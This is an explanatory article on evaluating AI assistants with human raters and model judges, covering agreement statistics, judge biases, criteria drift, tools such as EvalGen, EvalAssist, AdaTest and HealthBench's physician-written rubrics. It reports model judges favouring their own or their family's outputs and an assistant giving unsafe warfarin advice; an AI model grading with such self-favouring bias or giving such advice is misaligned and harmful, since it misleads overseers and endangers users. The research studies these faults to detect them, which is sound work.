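# Human-in-the-loop evaluation of AI assistants: how people and models test and improve them together

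## What it means to evaluate an assistant with people and models together

An AI assistant is a program that answers users' questions or carries out tasks for them. Most assistants today run on a large language model. Evaluating an assistant means finding out how good its outputs are, where they fail, and whether a change has made them better. People can do this by reading and grading the outputs, and a second language model can do it much faster. Human-in-the-loop evaluation divides the work between people and models.

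Suppose a user tells an assistant that they take warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, and asks whether ibuprofen is all right for a sore back. The assistant replies that ibuprofen works well for back pain, that an adult can take 200 to 400 milligrams every four to six hours with food, and that nobody should exceed 1,200 milligrams a day without medical advice. Checking each statement separately would show only that the reply is true. But the reply is hardly useful, because it ignores the combination the user asked about, and it is unsafe, because taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding.

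A person who makes such judgments is a rater, and a language model that makes them is a model judge (the research literature calls this "LLM-as-a-judge"). Each recorded judgment of one output is a label. To make labels comparable, evaluators write criteria, each a single checkable requirement, such as that the answer warns about bleeding, that it points to a safer painkiller or a pharmacist, and that its doses are right. A rubric is a set of criteria with weights or levels. If these three criteria carry five, three and two points, the warfarin answer earns two out of ten. To score the raters and judges themselves, evaluators need a reference label for each output, which everyone agrees to treat as correct. It usually comes from experts or from the majority of several raters, and it can be wrong.

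### Measuring agreement

The obvious way to check a judge is to count how often it gives the same label as a rater. That count misleads when one label is much commoner than the other. Suppose a rater and a model judge each label 100 answers:

| | Judge: safe | Judge: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Rater: safe | 87 | 3 |
| Rater: unsafe | 7 | 3 |

The rater and the judge agree on 90 of the 100 answers. The rater calls 90% of the answers safe and the judge 94%, so two parties labelling at random in those proportions would agree on 0.90 × 0.94 + 0.10 × 0.06 = 85.2% of them. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. Here that gives (0.90 − 0.852) / (1 − 0.852), or about 0.32. The low figure is appropriate because the judge missed seven of the ten unsafe answers. A judge that called everything safe would also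 agree with the rater 90% of the time, but its kappa would be zero.

In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) adopt a scale on which 0.41 to 0.60 counts as moderate agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial. They also warn against relying on correlation, because a judge that scores every answer lower than the raters do, by the same amount, correlates perfectly with them but disagrees on every score.

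Published gaps between raw agreement and kappa can reflect more than chance agreement. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 model judges on MT-Bench, a standard set of paired chatbot answers with human verdicts. The judges matched the people 79 to 85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. If the three possible verdicts (first better, second better, tie) were equally common, correcting 85% agreement for chance would still give a kappa of 0.775. Much of the remaining drop probably comes from the pairs that people called ties, which the raw percentage leaves out.

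### From human ratings to mixed designs

Human ratings were the first standard. Measures such as BLEU (2002) and ROUGE (2004) count the phrases a program's text shares with a reference text. They gave researchers a cheap substitute for human ratings on some tasks, but two good answers to an open question may share few words. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues showed that GPT-4, then a leading model, could agree with people about the quality of open-ended chat answers as often as people agreed with each other. They also described biases towards longer answers and towards answers shown in a particular position. Model judges spread quickly, but checks on them lagged behind. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) cites an analysis of text-generation papers in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used a model judge explicitly validated it against human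 judgment. Some companies now use mixed designs, in which a model labels nearly everything while people write the criteria, label a sample and correct the model.

### Why people alone do not suffice

Good human labels are expensive even for small jobs. To get reference scores for 1,200 short sentences, Vaugrante and Hagendorff collected ten ratings per sentence for sentiment and fifteen for toxicity. That came to about 15,000 ratings, at about £9.95 an hour. Specialists are scarcer and slower than general raters. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues published 13,760 model judgments of medical answers and consultations in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) before their physicians had finished a blinded review.

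People also disagree, and how much depends on the task. After training and a 350-task pilot, Han and colleagues' experts compared each answer with a known correct one and reached an average kappa of 0.80 with one another. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), three graduate-level language researchers had a looser task, judging which of two answers was better. After one was excluded under quality rules fixed in advance, the other two agreed on 266 of 400 pairs (66.5%), with a kappa of 0.48. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 35% agreement. An evaluator who uses one rater for such a task gets only one of several defensible opinions.

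### Known biases of model judges

Length is the best-known bias, and the 2026 measurements of it conflict. Ansari and colleagues had eight current models answer 620 questions from practising US physicians and then rank all eight answers. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better out of eight, after controlling for the question, the judge and the model that wrote it. This association doesn't show that length itself improved the rank, because a model that writes more than usual may be covering more of the question, and completeness was one of the five criteria. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, with values below 0.011 for all 21 judges.

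Soumik's *Judging the Judges* tested five judges on pairs of answers built to test for length bias. Llama and two Gemini models preferred the expanded answer, Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the concise one, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. Gemini 2.5 Flash clearly favored longer answers in this study but showed almost no length bias in Norman and colleagues' study, so the measured bias seems to depend on the test as much as on the judge. A low bias score on someone else's benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a judge will show little bias on one's own.

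The effect of order is easier to test. The evaluator shows the judge the same two answers twice, swapping their order, and checks whether it picks the same answer or the same position. The steadiest judge Norman and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, departed from an even split between positions by 0.2 percentage points. The least steady, Qwen 3 8B, departed by 19 points, so the answer in its favoured position won about 69% of the time. Awuni and colleagues tested four families of older open models and found that 55.4% of verdicts reversed when the order was swapped, compared with the 50% expected from random choices.

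Asking the judge again does not expose this fault. Of the judges tested for reliability on repeated runs, Qwen 3 8B scored highest, at 0.992 out of 1. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) reports a similar pattern for a small Llama model. It gave the same score all three times to 97.3% of 300 answers, but its scores correlated at only 0.275 with the average of nine raters.

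Formatting may bias judges more than the order of the answers does. Across Soumik's judges, style bias, mostly a preference for headings and bullet points over plain prose, ranged from 0.10 to 0.76, while position bias was at most 0.04.

Judges sometimes seem to have bad judgment only because they lack evidence, which can be supplied without a rater. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), no judge exceeded a balanced accuracy of 0.587 without seeing the source document (guessing gives 0.5), but every judge reached at least 0.775 with it.

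### A model grading its own kind

The circularity problem arises when the judge is the same model as the assistant, or a closely related one. It is hard to measure because a model that ranks its own answers first may have written the best ones. Ansari and colleagues therefore compared different judges' rankings of the same answer. They took the average rank that the seven outside judges gave an answer and subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it. If the outside judges rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, the bias is +2.

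All eight judges showed a positive bias, averaging 1.22 places and ranging from 0.32 (Qwen 3.8 27B) to 2.94 (GPT-5.6 Sol). The judges did not know who had written what, so hiding the names did not remove the bias. When the researchers revealed the names, it fell slightly, by 0.09 places.

Model judges seem to favor answers from their own model family partly because the wording is familiar. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, no judge scored its own outputs, yet judges supported answers from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than the other judges did. Text from their own family was also about twice as predictable to them, measured per word fragment. Controlling for that predictability reduced the family effect by 61%, though the researchers don't claim that predictability causes the effect.

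Other studies find less self-preference. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), eight of 20 models favoured their own outputs, nine marked them down and three were near neutral. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) subtracted human scores for the same answers and found no detectable family preference for answers from three models. That subtraction may matter, because Ansari and colleagues compare judges only with other judges. A model whose idea of good medicine differs from the panel's would therefore look biased even where it was right, and only the unfinished physician review could distinguish bias from correct judgement. Judges' preference for their own or their family's outputs looks common but far from universal, and is worth measuring for each judge.

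Shared blind spots are a deeper problem, because even a perfectly fair judge can have them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that a judge marks a wrong answer correct when it would have made the same mistake. It therefore overrates weaker models, especially models related to it, and underrates stronger ones, because it marks their correct answers wrong on questions it gets wrong. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a judge had to choose between two answers by a smaller model, one of which drew on a user's feedback. It picked that one 87.7% of the time on questions where the judge could have improved an answer unaided, and 72.2% of the time where it could not. If an assistant overlooks the warfarin, a judge built on the same model is poorly suited to catch the mistake.

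Adding judges helps less when their errors are correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the nine judges' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.391. The standard formula for the equivalent number of independent votes is k / (1 + (k − 1) × r), where k is the number of judges and r is the correlation. For this panel, it gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

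This also applies to more favourable results. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges were 96.5% accurate on average at marking answers to very hard exam questions. The judges were given the verified answer, which makes the task far easier than grading the warfarin reply. For 553 of the 600 items, the reference label was the verdict given by at least 90% of the judge set-ups, so an error shared by nearly all of them would have counted as correct. Such errors are probably rare when the right answer is supplied, but the study's design could not have detected them.

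Google issued guidance on auditing model judges in October 2026. According to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026), it advises teams to run a judge repeatedly on the same output, compare it with human experts using a chance-corrected measure, and use several judges, either one per criterion or at least two different models. Only the comparison with experts brings in information from outside the models. Google also suggests that consensus between models can reveal decay in the evaluation without immediate human review. The nine-judge result is a reason to be wary of this suggestion, since two models may agree because they make the same mistakes.

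### Three things called "human in the loop"

In evaluation, "human in the loop" means that people help judge an assistant's outputs during testing. Elsewhere it often means that a person approves an agent's actions while it works, such as confirming a payment before the agent sends it. That approval is a safeguard, and it succeeds if it stops bad actions in time, whether or not anyone learns how frequent they are. The phrase is also used in studies that test a person and an AI as a pair, such as those measuring whether physicians diagnose better with an assistant than without one. A good result in any of these settings is weak evidence about the others.

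In *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) classify systems differently, by who is in control. They use "human-in-the-loop" only for systems where the AI decides and people supply labels, corrections or advice. They use "AI-in-the-loop" for systems where a person decides with the AI's support, such as a program that reminds a physician that a patient is diabetic before she prescribes steroids. Evaluation can be human-in-the-loop, as when a model judge labels everything and refers doubtful cases to people, or AI-in-the-loop, as when a rater reads a model's critique and then chooses the label.

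### The jobs to be divided

Evaluating and improving an assistant involves choosing the criteria, finding test cases likely to expose failures, judging the outputs, checking the judges, estimating overall quality from labels that vary in reliability, and repairing the assistant. People or models can do each job. The hope is that they will judge more accurately together than either would alone, which is called complementarity.

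How people take part in an evaluation matters as much as whether they do. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* (Dietz) objects to the two usual ways of involving them. Raters who see the model judge's score first tend to be pulled towards it (anchoring). Raters who grade long answers unaided label erratically, and their standards shift as they go (criteria drift). Dietz would instead have experts decide which pieces of information an answer must contain and have a model look for them. For example, a pharmacist would write "warns about bleeding" once, and the model would check ten thousand replies for that warning.

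Netflix has described a fuller division of labor between people and models, for a system that writes one-sentence reasons for recommending a title. According to a Japanese account, FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026), the system wrote several hundred thousand of these sentences a week during trials. Checking even 100,000 a week, at a minute each, would take about forty full-time reviewers, so a model judge passes or fails each sentence and gives its reason. In-house experts set the criteria and write difficult borderline cases by hand, and trained raters supply reference labels with written reasons. Another model compares the judge's reasons with the raters' to catch sentences that the judge rejected for the wrong reason. Where the judge errs, a further model redrafts the rubric. Failed sentences go back to the writing model with the judge's objection, and Netflix discards doubtful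 ones. People regrade about 300 sentences a week, send the judge back for adjustment when it drifts from their labels, and approve every change to the rubric before it takes effect. Netflix reported a statistically significant difference from its trials but not the size of that difference, so how much this supervision helps remains unknown.

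## Deciding what counts as a good answer

A model can propose criteria for an assistant in seconds, but it is poor at identifying which ones the assistant's makers or users care about. People are better at this, but they often can't state a requirement until they see an answer that violates it. Tools for writing criteria combine model suggestions with human judgment, and they differ mainly in whether the person or the model goes first.

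### EvalGen: the model proposes, a person grades

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) presents EvalGen, a tool for developers who have written a prompt for an assistant and have too many outputs to grade by hand. GPT-4 first reads the prompt and proposes criteria in plain language, such as a word limit or a ban on personal information. The developer edits the list and chooses whether code or a model judge should test each criterion. GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each criterion. Each check is a short Python function or a prompt for a model judge, and it marks each output as a pass or a fail.

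Meanwhile, the developer grades outputs one at a time with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. EvalGen treats an output as more suspect if it fails checks that most other outputs pass, and it alternates between showing more suspect and less suspect outputs. After every grade, it recalculates how well each candidate check matches the grades so far. When the developer stops, EvalGen keeps the check that best matches the grades for each criterion and shows how well these checks together match the grades.

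The match depends on two rates. Coverage is the share of bad outputs that the checks fail, and the false failure rate (FFR) is the share of good outputs that they fail. EvalGen combines them in a harmonic mean, which is low if either part is poor:

Alignment = 2 × coverage × (1 − FFR) / (coverage + (1 − FFR))

Suppose a developer grades 16 outputs and rejects six. A check that fails four of those six and one of the ten good outputs has a coverage of 0.67, an FFR of 0.10 and an alignment of 0.77. A stricter check that fails all six bad outputs and five good ones has an alignment of 0.67, and a check that fails every output has an alignment of zero.

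The measure is crude for any single criterion, because a thumbs-down doesn't record what was wrong. If the developer rejected four outputs for revealing a patient's age and two for their length, a perfect length check would have a coverage of only 0.33. Several people who tried EvalGen asked to grade each criterion separately.

The researchers compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier system that generates criteria and selects checks without asking anyone which criteria matter. On 100 product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad outputs and SPADE's nine caught 49%, while both systems wrongly failed 39% of the good ones. On 84 sets of notes from medical consultations, both systems caught a third of the bad outputs and wrongly failed a tenth of the good ones, though EvalGen used three checks and SPADE five. EvalGen also needed only 16 grades per task, whereas SPADE had a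 label for every output.

This test was limited because the researchers supplied the criteria themselves and two of them graded all the outputs. The checks were also far too inaccurate to run alone, since they missed 18 of the 27 bad medical notes and rejected about 20 of the 51 good product descriptions.

Nine practitioners each spent up to 40 minutes writing checks for an assistant that picks out well-known people and things in tweets. Seven had GPT-4 propose criteria before they graded anything, and two graded first. Eight liked the suggestions, and one said they cured "writer's block". But when asked whether the final checks matched their own grades, on a scale from 1 to 7, the practitioners gave answers from 1 to 6, with a median of 4.

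### Criteria drift

Shankar and colleagues attribute the low ratings mainly to people still working out their criteria while they graded. They call this criteria drift. Some participants wanted to add a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted an existing one. Two participants at first rejected any output that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often the assistant did this, both wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns.

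All nine participants had a criterion against hashtags, but one wanted the assistant to ignore "#Nike" altogether, while another wanted it to list "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the symbol, so the check matched only one participant's grades. The other participant had worked out what the criterion meant only after grading several outputs.

Drift isn't always an improvement. A rater who discovers that hashtags matter has learned something about the task. But if a rater relaxes "all" to "most" because the assistant keeps failing, the grades look the same whether the rater has realised that the rule was too strict or is lowering the standard to suit the assistant.

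A rater's standard can change as they see more outputs, which is a problem for any method that fixes its criteria beforehand. The usual way to check a model judge is to collect reference labels once and measure how often the judge agrees with them. If the rater's standard changed partway through, the early and late labels follow different rules, and a judge that applied either rule perfectly would still appear to make mistakes. Asking raters to be consistent doesn't solve this. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they thought acceptable, in order to match their earlier grades.

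Showing people some outputs before asking them for criteria should help. For *Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Pan, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight practitioners about an earlier tool, and one had struggled because he had to provide criteria before he could see any outputs. But even the EvalGen participants who graded outputs first kept revising their criteria. Shankar and colleagues suspect that criteria never become final, because they depend on what the assistant produces. The 40-minute sessions were too short to establish this, though a new version of the assistant could plausibly fail in new ways and lead people to revise their criteria again.

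The warfarin question shows how much one criterion added late can matter. Suppose an evaluator fixes four criteria in advance, and two assistants give new answers that both warn about bleeding and suggest paracetamol instead of ibuprofen. Answer A is more thorough, but it ends by telling users who still prefer ibuprofen to skip their warfarin for a couple of days. This is dangerous because stopping warfarin can allow a clot to form. None of the four criteria forbids this advice, and the rater notices the problem only while grading. Each answer's score is the points it earns divided by the 12 available.

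| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the combination can cause serious bleeding | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Suggests a safer painkiller or asking a pharmacist | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gives a correct maximum dose for the safer painkiller | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Lists signs of bleeding that need urgent care | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Score on four criteria** | | **12/12 (100%)** | **8/12 (67%)** |
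| Added later: tells the user to stop warfarin without medical advice | −6 | −6 | 0 |
| **Score on five criteria** | | **6/12 (50%)** | **8/12 (67%)** |

The new criterion puts B ahead. A four-point penalty would have produced a tie, so the ranking also depends on a weight the evaluator chose after reading both answers. The evaluator must now go back to every answer already scored. If each criterion has its own label, only the new criterion needs checking, but answers with a single overall grade have to be graded again.

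Standards can also shift over months, even when nobody writes criteria. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and can vote that both are bad. The votes were cast between May 2023 and August 2024, and all of them compared models that had not changed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month; the average share was 17.1%. The share also rose among votes from the same network address, so a change in who was voting can't fully explain the increase. Harder questions might explain part of it, because the researchers controlled for tags describing each question's difficulty but did not have the questions themselves.

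Preferences between the two models held steady in 2024, which suggests that this kind of drift affects comparisons less than pass marks. It may be possible to correct pass marks for drift. When Chen and colleagues used other models' pairs to estimate each month's drift and subtracted it, the average rise fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. An evaluator who reports pass rates could make a similar correction by having raters regrade a fixed set of old answers each time.

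### What practitioners did with EvalAssist

EvalAssist is a tool for refining criteria by trying them out on a model judge. Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues (2025) gave it to 15 practitioners at IBM for three tasks: judging summaries of an article, how inclusive a party invitation was, and whether a chatbot's answers were faithful to a company document. Each person did each task twice, once with the judge labelling answers one at a time and once with it comparing them in pairs. People wrote a criterion, ran the judge, read its explanations and revised the criterion until they were satisfied.

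The 15 people were satisfied quickly, running 131 evaluations over 90 tasks, or about 1.5 per task. They ran 0.72 more per task when the judge labelled answers one at a time rather than in pairs. That implies about 1.8 runs per task for single answers and 1.1 for pairs, so nearly everyone working with pairs ran the judge once and stopped.

In the single-answer version, 37% of the refinements made the definition more specific, and 18% replaced the judge with a different model. Some people made their criteria too specific. One criterion for a good summary required it to describe a dress worn by Vivien Leigh, with the price and date, which made the criterion useless for any other article. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which presents a scoring tool called Attune, suggests addressing this by comparing many scored outputs to find what those with the same score share and what separates them from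 the rest.

People also disagreed about what "inclusive" meant. Some thought an inclusive invitation should name every holiday, and others thought it should name none. One person checked that the gift exchange cost no more than $40. A judge could match any one of these people perfectly and still be wrong by the others' standards, so a team has to agree on what "inclusive" means before it measures agreement with the judge.

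Some participants changed their expected labels after reading the judge's explanations. Anchoring may explain some of these changes, though one participant said the judge had been more accurate than they were on their own criterion. Either way, changing the labels raises agreement without improving the judge, and so does switching models until one happens to agree. A team could guard against both problems by labelling some answers before running any judge and using those answers only for a final check.

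### People mark the facts, the model finds them

*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) reverses EvalGen's order and does not allow the model to propose criteria. The method builds on "nuggets", the information-retrieval term for single pieces of information that a good answer should contain. Evaluators at TREC, a series of search-engine evaluations, have used nuggets for more than two decades.

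In Dietz's tool, an expert reads answers from several systems, in random order and with the systems' names hidden. The expert highlights passages that matter or types short notes, and marks each fact as one that an answer must have, should have or must avoid. In Dietz's example, the question is about the effects of the avocado trade, and the expert notes a "rise in criminal activity due to avocado popularity". A model rewrites the note as a question that makes sense on its own, and the expert can edit the wording.

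Before saving the fact, the expert can click "Check Impact". The model then searches all the answers for it and shows matching quotations, each graded from 1 (the answer only touches on the topic) to 5 (full coverage). The expert can then see whether the wording is too narrow to match any answer, or so broad that it matches every answer and can't separate good systems from mediocre ones. Once the list of facts is complete, the expert sees how it ranks the systems and can adjust the weights or view the effect of one fact alone.

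Every criterion in this design comes from something a person did, and adding one late takes little work. In the warfarin example, the rater would add "stop taking warfarin" to the facts to avoid, and the model would search the old answers for it. Dietz says that the preview prevents criteria drift. It should catch badly worded facts early, but it can't reveal a danger that isn't in any answer the expert has read. In the last step, an expert who adjusts the weights until the ranking looks right may end up with a rubric that merely confirms their first impression.

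The paper presents a prototype and reports no test with users, so the case for it rests on the design and on earlier work with nuggets, including tests of the matching step. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024) describes how annotators at NIST, the US standards institute, marked whether each answer supported each fact fully, partly or not at all, without seeing any model's labels. *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) compares such labels with a model's. On facts that a model had drafted and people had edited, both labels were "not supported" in 47.6% of cases and "supported" in 23.8%, so they agreed at least 71.4% of the time. The model's labels were slightly stricter than the annotators'.

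### Who should write the first draft

Dietz argues that the evaluation becomes circular again when a model proposes the facts. The TREC comparison is mildly reassuring, since model-drafted facts did not noticeably increase agreement between model and human matching. They likely would have if models simply found their own wording easier to recognise. But this result does not show whether the model had drafted the right facts.

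Experts still seem to choose better criteria than models do. A 2026 survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, cites a benchmark on which replacing model-written criteria with expert ones raised judges' accuracy by about 27%. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) helps explain why. Its rubrics for financial research matched between 40.7% and 80.8% of the experts' criteria, depending on the benchmark, when a match had to include the expected value. Rival methods named more of the experts' topics but left out the values, and one of them, Qworld, agreed least with expert scoring on all three benchmarks. For the paracetamol in the warfarin example, a criterion without the value would be "mentions a daily limit", and one with it would be "gives the standard adult limit of 4,000 milligrams". The experts' rubrics had flaws too. On the benchmark with the lowest match, they listed many facts that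 the question hadn't asked for.

Some projects use both experts and models to write rubrics. For *ICBCBench* (2026), a test of financial reports, experts drafted the rubrics, GPT-5.4 refined them, and at least three more experts reviewed the result. *ProfBench* (2025), which covers chemistry, physics, consulting and finance, instead barred its experts from using a language model at all.

Models may be more useful for finding unclear criteria than for inventing new ones. In *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), five model judges graded the same work three times each. Experts had also found the criteria the judges disagreed on most to be under-specified in an independent audit, and those criteria went back to experts for revision. *FinResearchBench II* (2026) is stricter and keeps only criteria that three models all apply the same way. On 4,052 test judgments, the models agreed with financial analysts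 slightly more than the analysts agreed with one another (average kappas of 0.694 and 0.622). When the models disagreed, the analysts also disagreed 60% of the time.

Rewriting a disputed criterion looks safer than deleting it, because deletion favours requirements that models already apply easily, and models that all agree can all be wrong.

### HealthBench: physicians write, a model applies

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) is the largest well-documented case of experts writing criteria for a model to apply. It contains 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 distinct criteria, and 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries helped to build it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that an answer receives a criterion's points, which can be positive or negative, if it meets that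 criterion. The scoring works like the warfarin table, and GPT-4.1 decides whether the answer meets each criterion.

OpenAI tested this grader, GPT-4.1, against physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) describes the data, which contain 60,896 physician judgments on 29,511 pairs of an answer and a criterion. GPT-4.1 reached a macro F1 of 0.709. An F1 score combines how often a grader's "met" verdicts are right with the share of truly met criteria it finds, and macro F1 averages that score with the equivalent one for "not met". Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a grader that marked every criterion as met would score about 0.44. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. That is a modest standard, because the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

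The test covered only 34 general criteria that many conversations share, such as whether an answer refers an emergency to urgent care. Most of HealthBench's criteria are specific to one conversation. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reused the benchmark to grade 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above search results, and 85% of the 41,180 criteria involved were written for a particular conversation. The grader's reliability on most of the score is therefore still largely assumed.

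*MeditronFO* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that general and specific criteria can substitute for each other. A newer grader, Gemma-4-31B, scored 0.698 on the same physician labels, against 0.672 for the physicians themselves. But it was stricter than GPT-4.1 on the general criteria and more lenient on the specific ones. Adding a constant therefore can't convert one grader's scores into the other's, so comparisons between assistants are only safe when the same grader marked them all.

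A grader may also pay less attention to the criterion than it should. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), researchers took 1,000 HealthBench conversations, kept the answers and reversed the meaning of the criteria. A careful judge should have reversed every verdict, but the judge they tested did so for only 16.8% of the answers from a Gemma model and 32.2% of those from a Llama model. Some of the reversed criteria may have been faulty, because a small model, Mistral-7B, wrote them and the researchers only spot-checked them by hand. Even so, the rates are low enough to justify trying a few reversed criteria on any new judge.

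Newer benchmarks extend the approach. *ClinConsensus* (2026) applies it to Chinese medical models and tests the automated judge on 82,500 rubric decisions, a much broader check than one based on 34 general criteria. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), HealthBench Professional has 525 cases based on clinicians' own questions, uses criteria that physicians wrote for each case, and adjusts for answer length. OpenAI released it alongside ChatGPT for Clinicians and reported that GPT-5.4 beat physicians who had unlimited time and web access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*.

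In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether rubrics of this kind detect mistakes their writers had not foreseen. They took model answers to questions from HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and a third benchmark, and had another model insert one medical error into each, such as a wrong dose or a missed drug interaction. Clinicians reviewed a sample of the altered answers and judged in 80.3% of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. The researchers then scored the original and altered answers on the same rubric.

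Ties were the most common result on all three benchmarks. With each tie counted as half a win, the original answer won 59.9% of comparisons under HealthBench's rubrics, where 50% would mean the rubrics did not distinguish between the answers. The figure for HealthBench Professional was close to 50%, probably in part because its rubrics averaged only 2.16 criteria per question, against 11.45 for HealthBench. So GPT-5.4's higher score than physicians on HealthBench Professional is weak evidence that its answers were free of such errors.

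Rubrics caught planted errors most often when a criterion named the fact that the error changed. Physicians had often anticipated wrong treatments and failures to send a patient to hospital. The reviewers agreed that wrong doses mattered, but these were among the errors that rubrics caught least often, because nobody can list every wrong number in advance. This is the practical drawback of fixing the criteria before seeing the answers. Natural errors may be easier or harder to catch than planted ones.

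Farrow and colleagues tried two repairs. Adding a criterion for each known type of error caught 90.6% of the fabricated evidence, but it also flagged real studies as fabricated, especially those published after the grader's training data ended. They also tried checking each claim in an answer against search results, without using the rubric. On 380 pairs that the rubrics had scored as ties, this caught about 78% of the planted errors, but it also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had verified the original answers, so some of the flagged claims may be wrong, and a clinician would have to check them.

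## Searching for failures together

A rubric can catch a bad answer only if somebody asks the assistant a question that produces one. The warfarin question exposes a fault because whoever wrote it knew that warfarin and ibuprofen are dangerous together. People with such knowledge write questions slowly and run out of ideas. A language model can write hundreds in a few minutes, but many will be irrelevant, and the model may be wrong about what counts as a good answer. Mixed methods therefore usually have a person choose which areas to test and a model write the tests.

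### AdaTest: the model writes, the person selects

*Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) presents an early tool of this kind, AdaTest. Most of the systems it tested were much simpler than today's assistants. One was a sentiment classifier, a program that labels text as positive, negative or neutral. Each test pairs an input with an expectation, for example that the classifier will not label "I am a racial minority" as negative. A topic holds tests on the same subject and can contain narrower topics.

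The person begins with a few tests on a topic, all of which the classifier may pass. AdaTest copies about seven into a prompt for GPT-3, then a leading language model. It tends to put those closest to failing last, where they influence GPT-3's output most. GPT-3 typically writes 25 to 150 similar tests. AdaTest runs them all, gives each a failure score (here, the classifier's confidence in the wrong label) and lists the highest scores first. The person reads only the top few, discards any whose expected result is wrong, and files the rest under the topic or a new, narrower one. AdaTest draws on these tests for the next prompt, so the suggestions move towards failures the person considers valid.

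One of Ribeiro and Lundberg's testers was looking for complaints that the classifier would mislabel as praise. The first suggestion the tester kept was a blunt statement that something was not good, and the classifier's confidence that it was positive was 0. The next three were milder complaints about food, each beginning with "I didn't think". The classifier's confidence rose to 0.28 for the one about pizza, 0.60 for escargot and 0.94 for eggs, so it mislabeled the complaint about eggs as praise.

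The person's main contribution is to decide which tests are valid. GPT-3 once generated a test that said the classifier should not label "I am tired of being silenced" as negative. The person ignored the test because the sentence is negative. Keeping it could have led GPT-3 to repeat the mistake in the next round.

The same loop could start from the warfarin question and move on to aspirin, St John's wort and an antifungal mouth gel, all of which interact with warfarin. Scoring would be harder than for a classifier, whose label is either right or wrong, because a model judge would have to score a whole paragraph. If the judge misses the mouth gel interaction, it will give a dangerous answer a low failure score, and a person who reads only the highest-scoring answers won't see it.

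### What AdaTest's user studies found

Ribeiro and Lundberg report that AdaTest made people 5 to 10 times more effective at finding bugs. The lower figure comes from an experiment with ten people who had a background in machine learning. They had eight minutes per task to find failures in the sentiment classifier or in GPT-2, an early language model that completed sentences. They used AdaTest for half the tasks and CheckList, which helps people write tests from templates, for the other half. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest, not counting invalid tests and near-duplicates.

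The higher figure comes from a study of 24 people with no technical background, half of them progressive and half conservative. They looked for acceptable political statements that a content-moderation model would classify as toxic. For each topic, they wrote statements by hand for five minutes and then used AdaTest for ten. They found about ten times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. Because they always used AdaTest second, practice could explain part of the gain. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice accounts for a factor of 2.5 at most, so people would still find failures about four times as fast with AdaTest.

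The testers wrote statements for both political sides. Other people then judged which statements they could imagine posting themselves, and they accepted twice as many from testers who shared their politics as from testers who were role-playing. Even when a model supplies hundreds of sentences, testers from the groups that a system affects are still needed.

AdaTest also widened the search in a small case study. A bilingual speaker spent 20 minutes looking for gender errors in a commercial translation system, partly by hand and partly with AdaTest. By hand, they tried combinations of 15 subjects and 11 predicates, all about relatives and jobs, and found four errors. With AdaTest, they found 32 errors involving 30 subjects and 27 predicates.

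All these studies compared people working with a model to people working without one. They show that GPT-3 helped people, but not how much people helped GPT-3, because none had GPT-3 search for failures alone. Testers can also score more failures per minute by finding many variants of one fault. Those variants are still useful in AdaTest's repair loop, which retrains the system on its failures.

### AdaTest++: more control for the person

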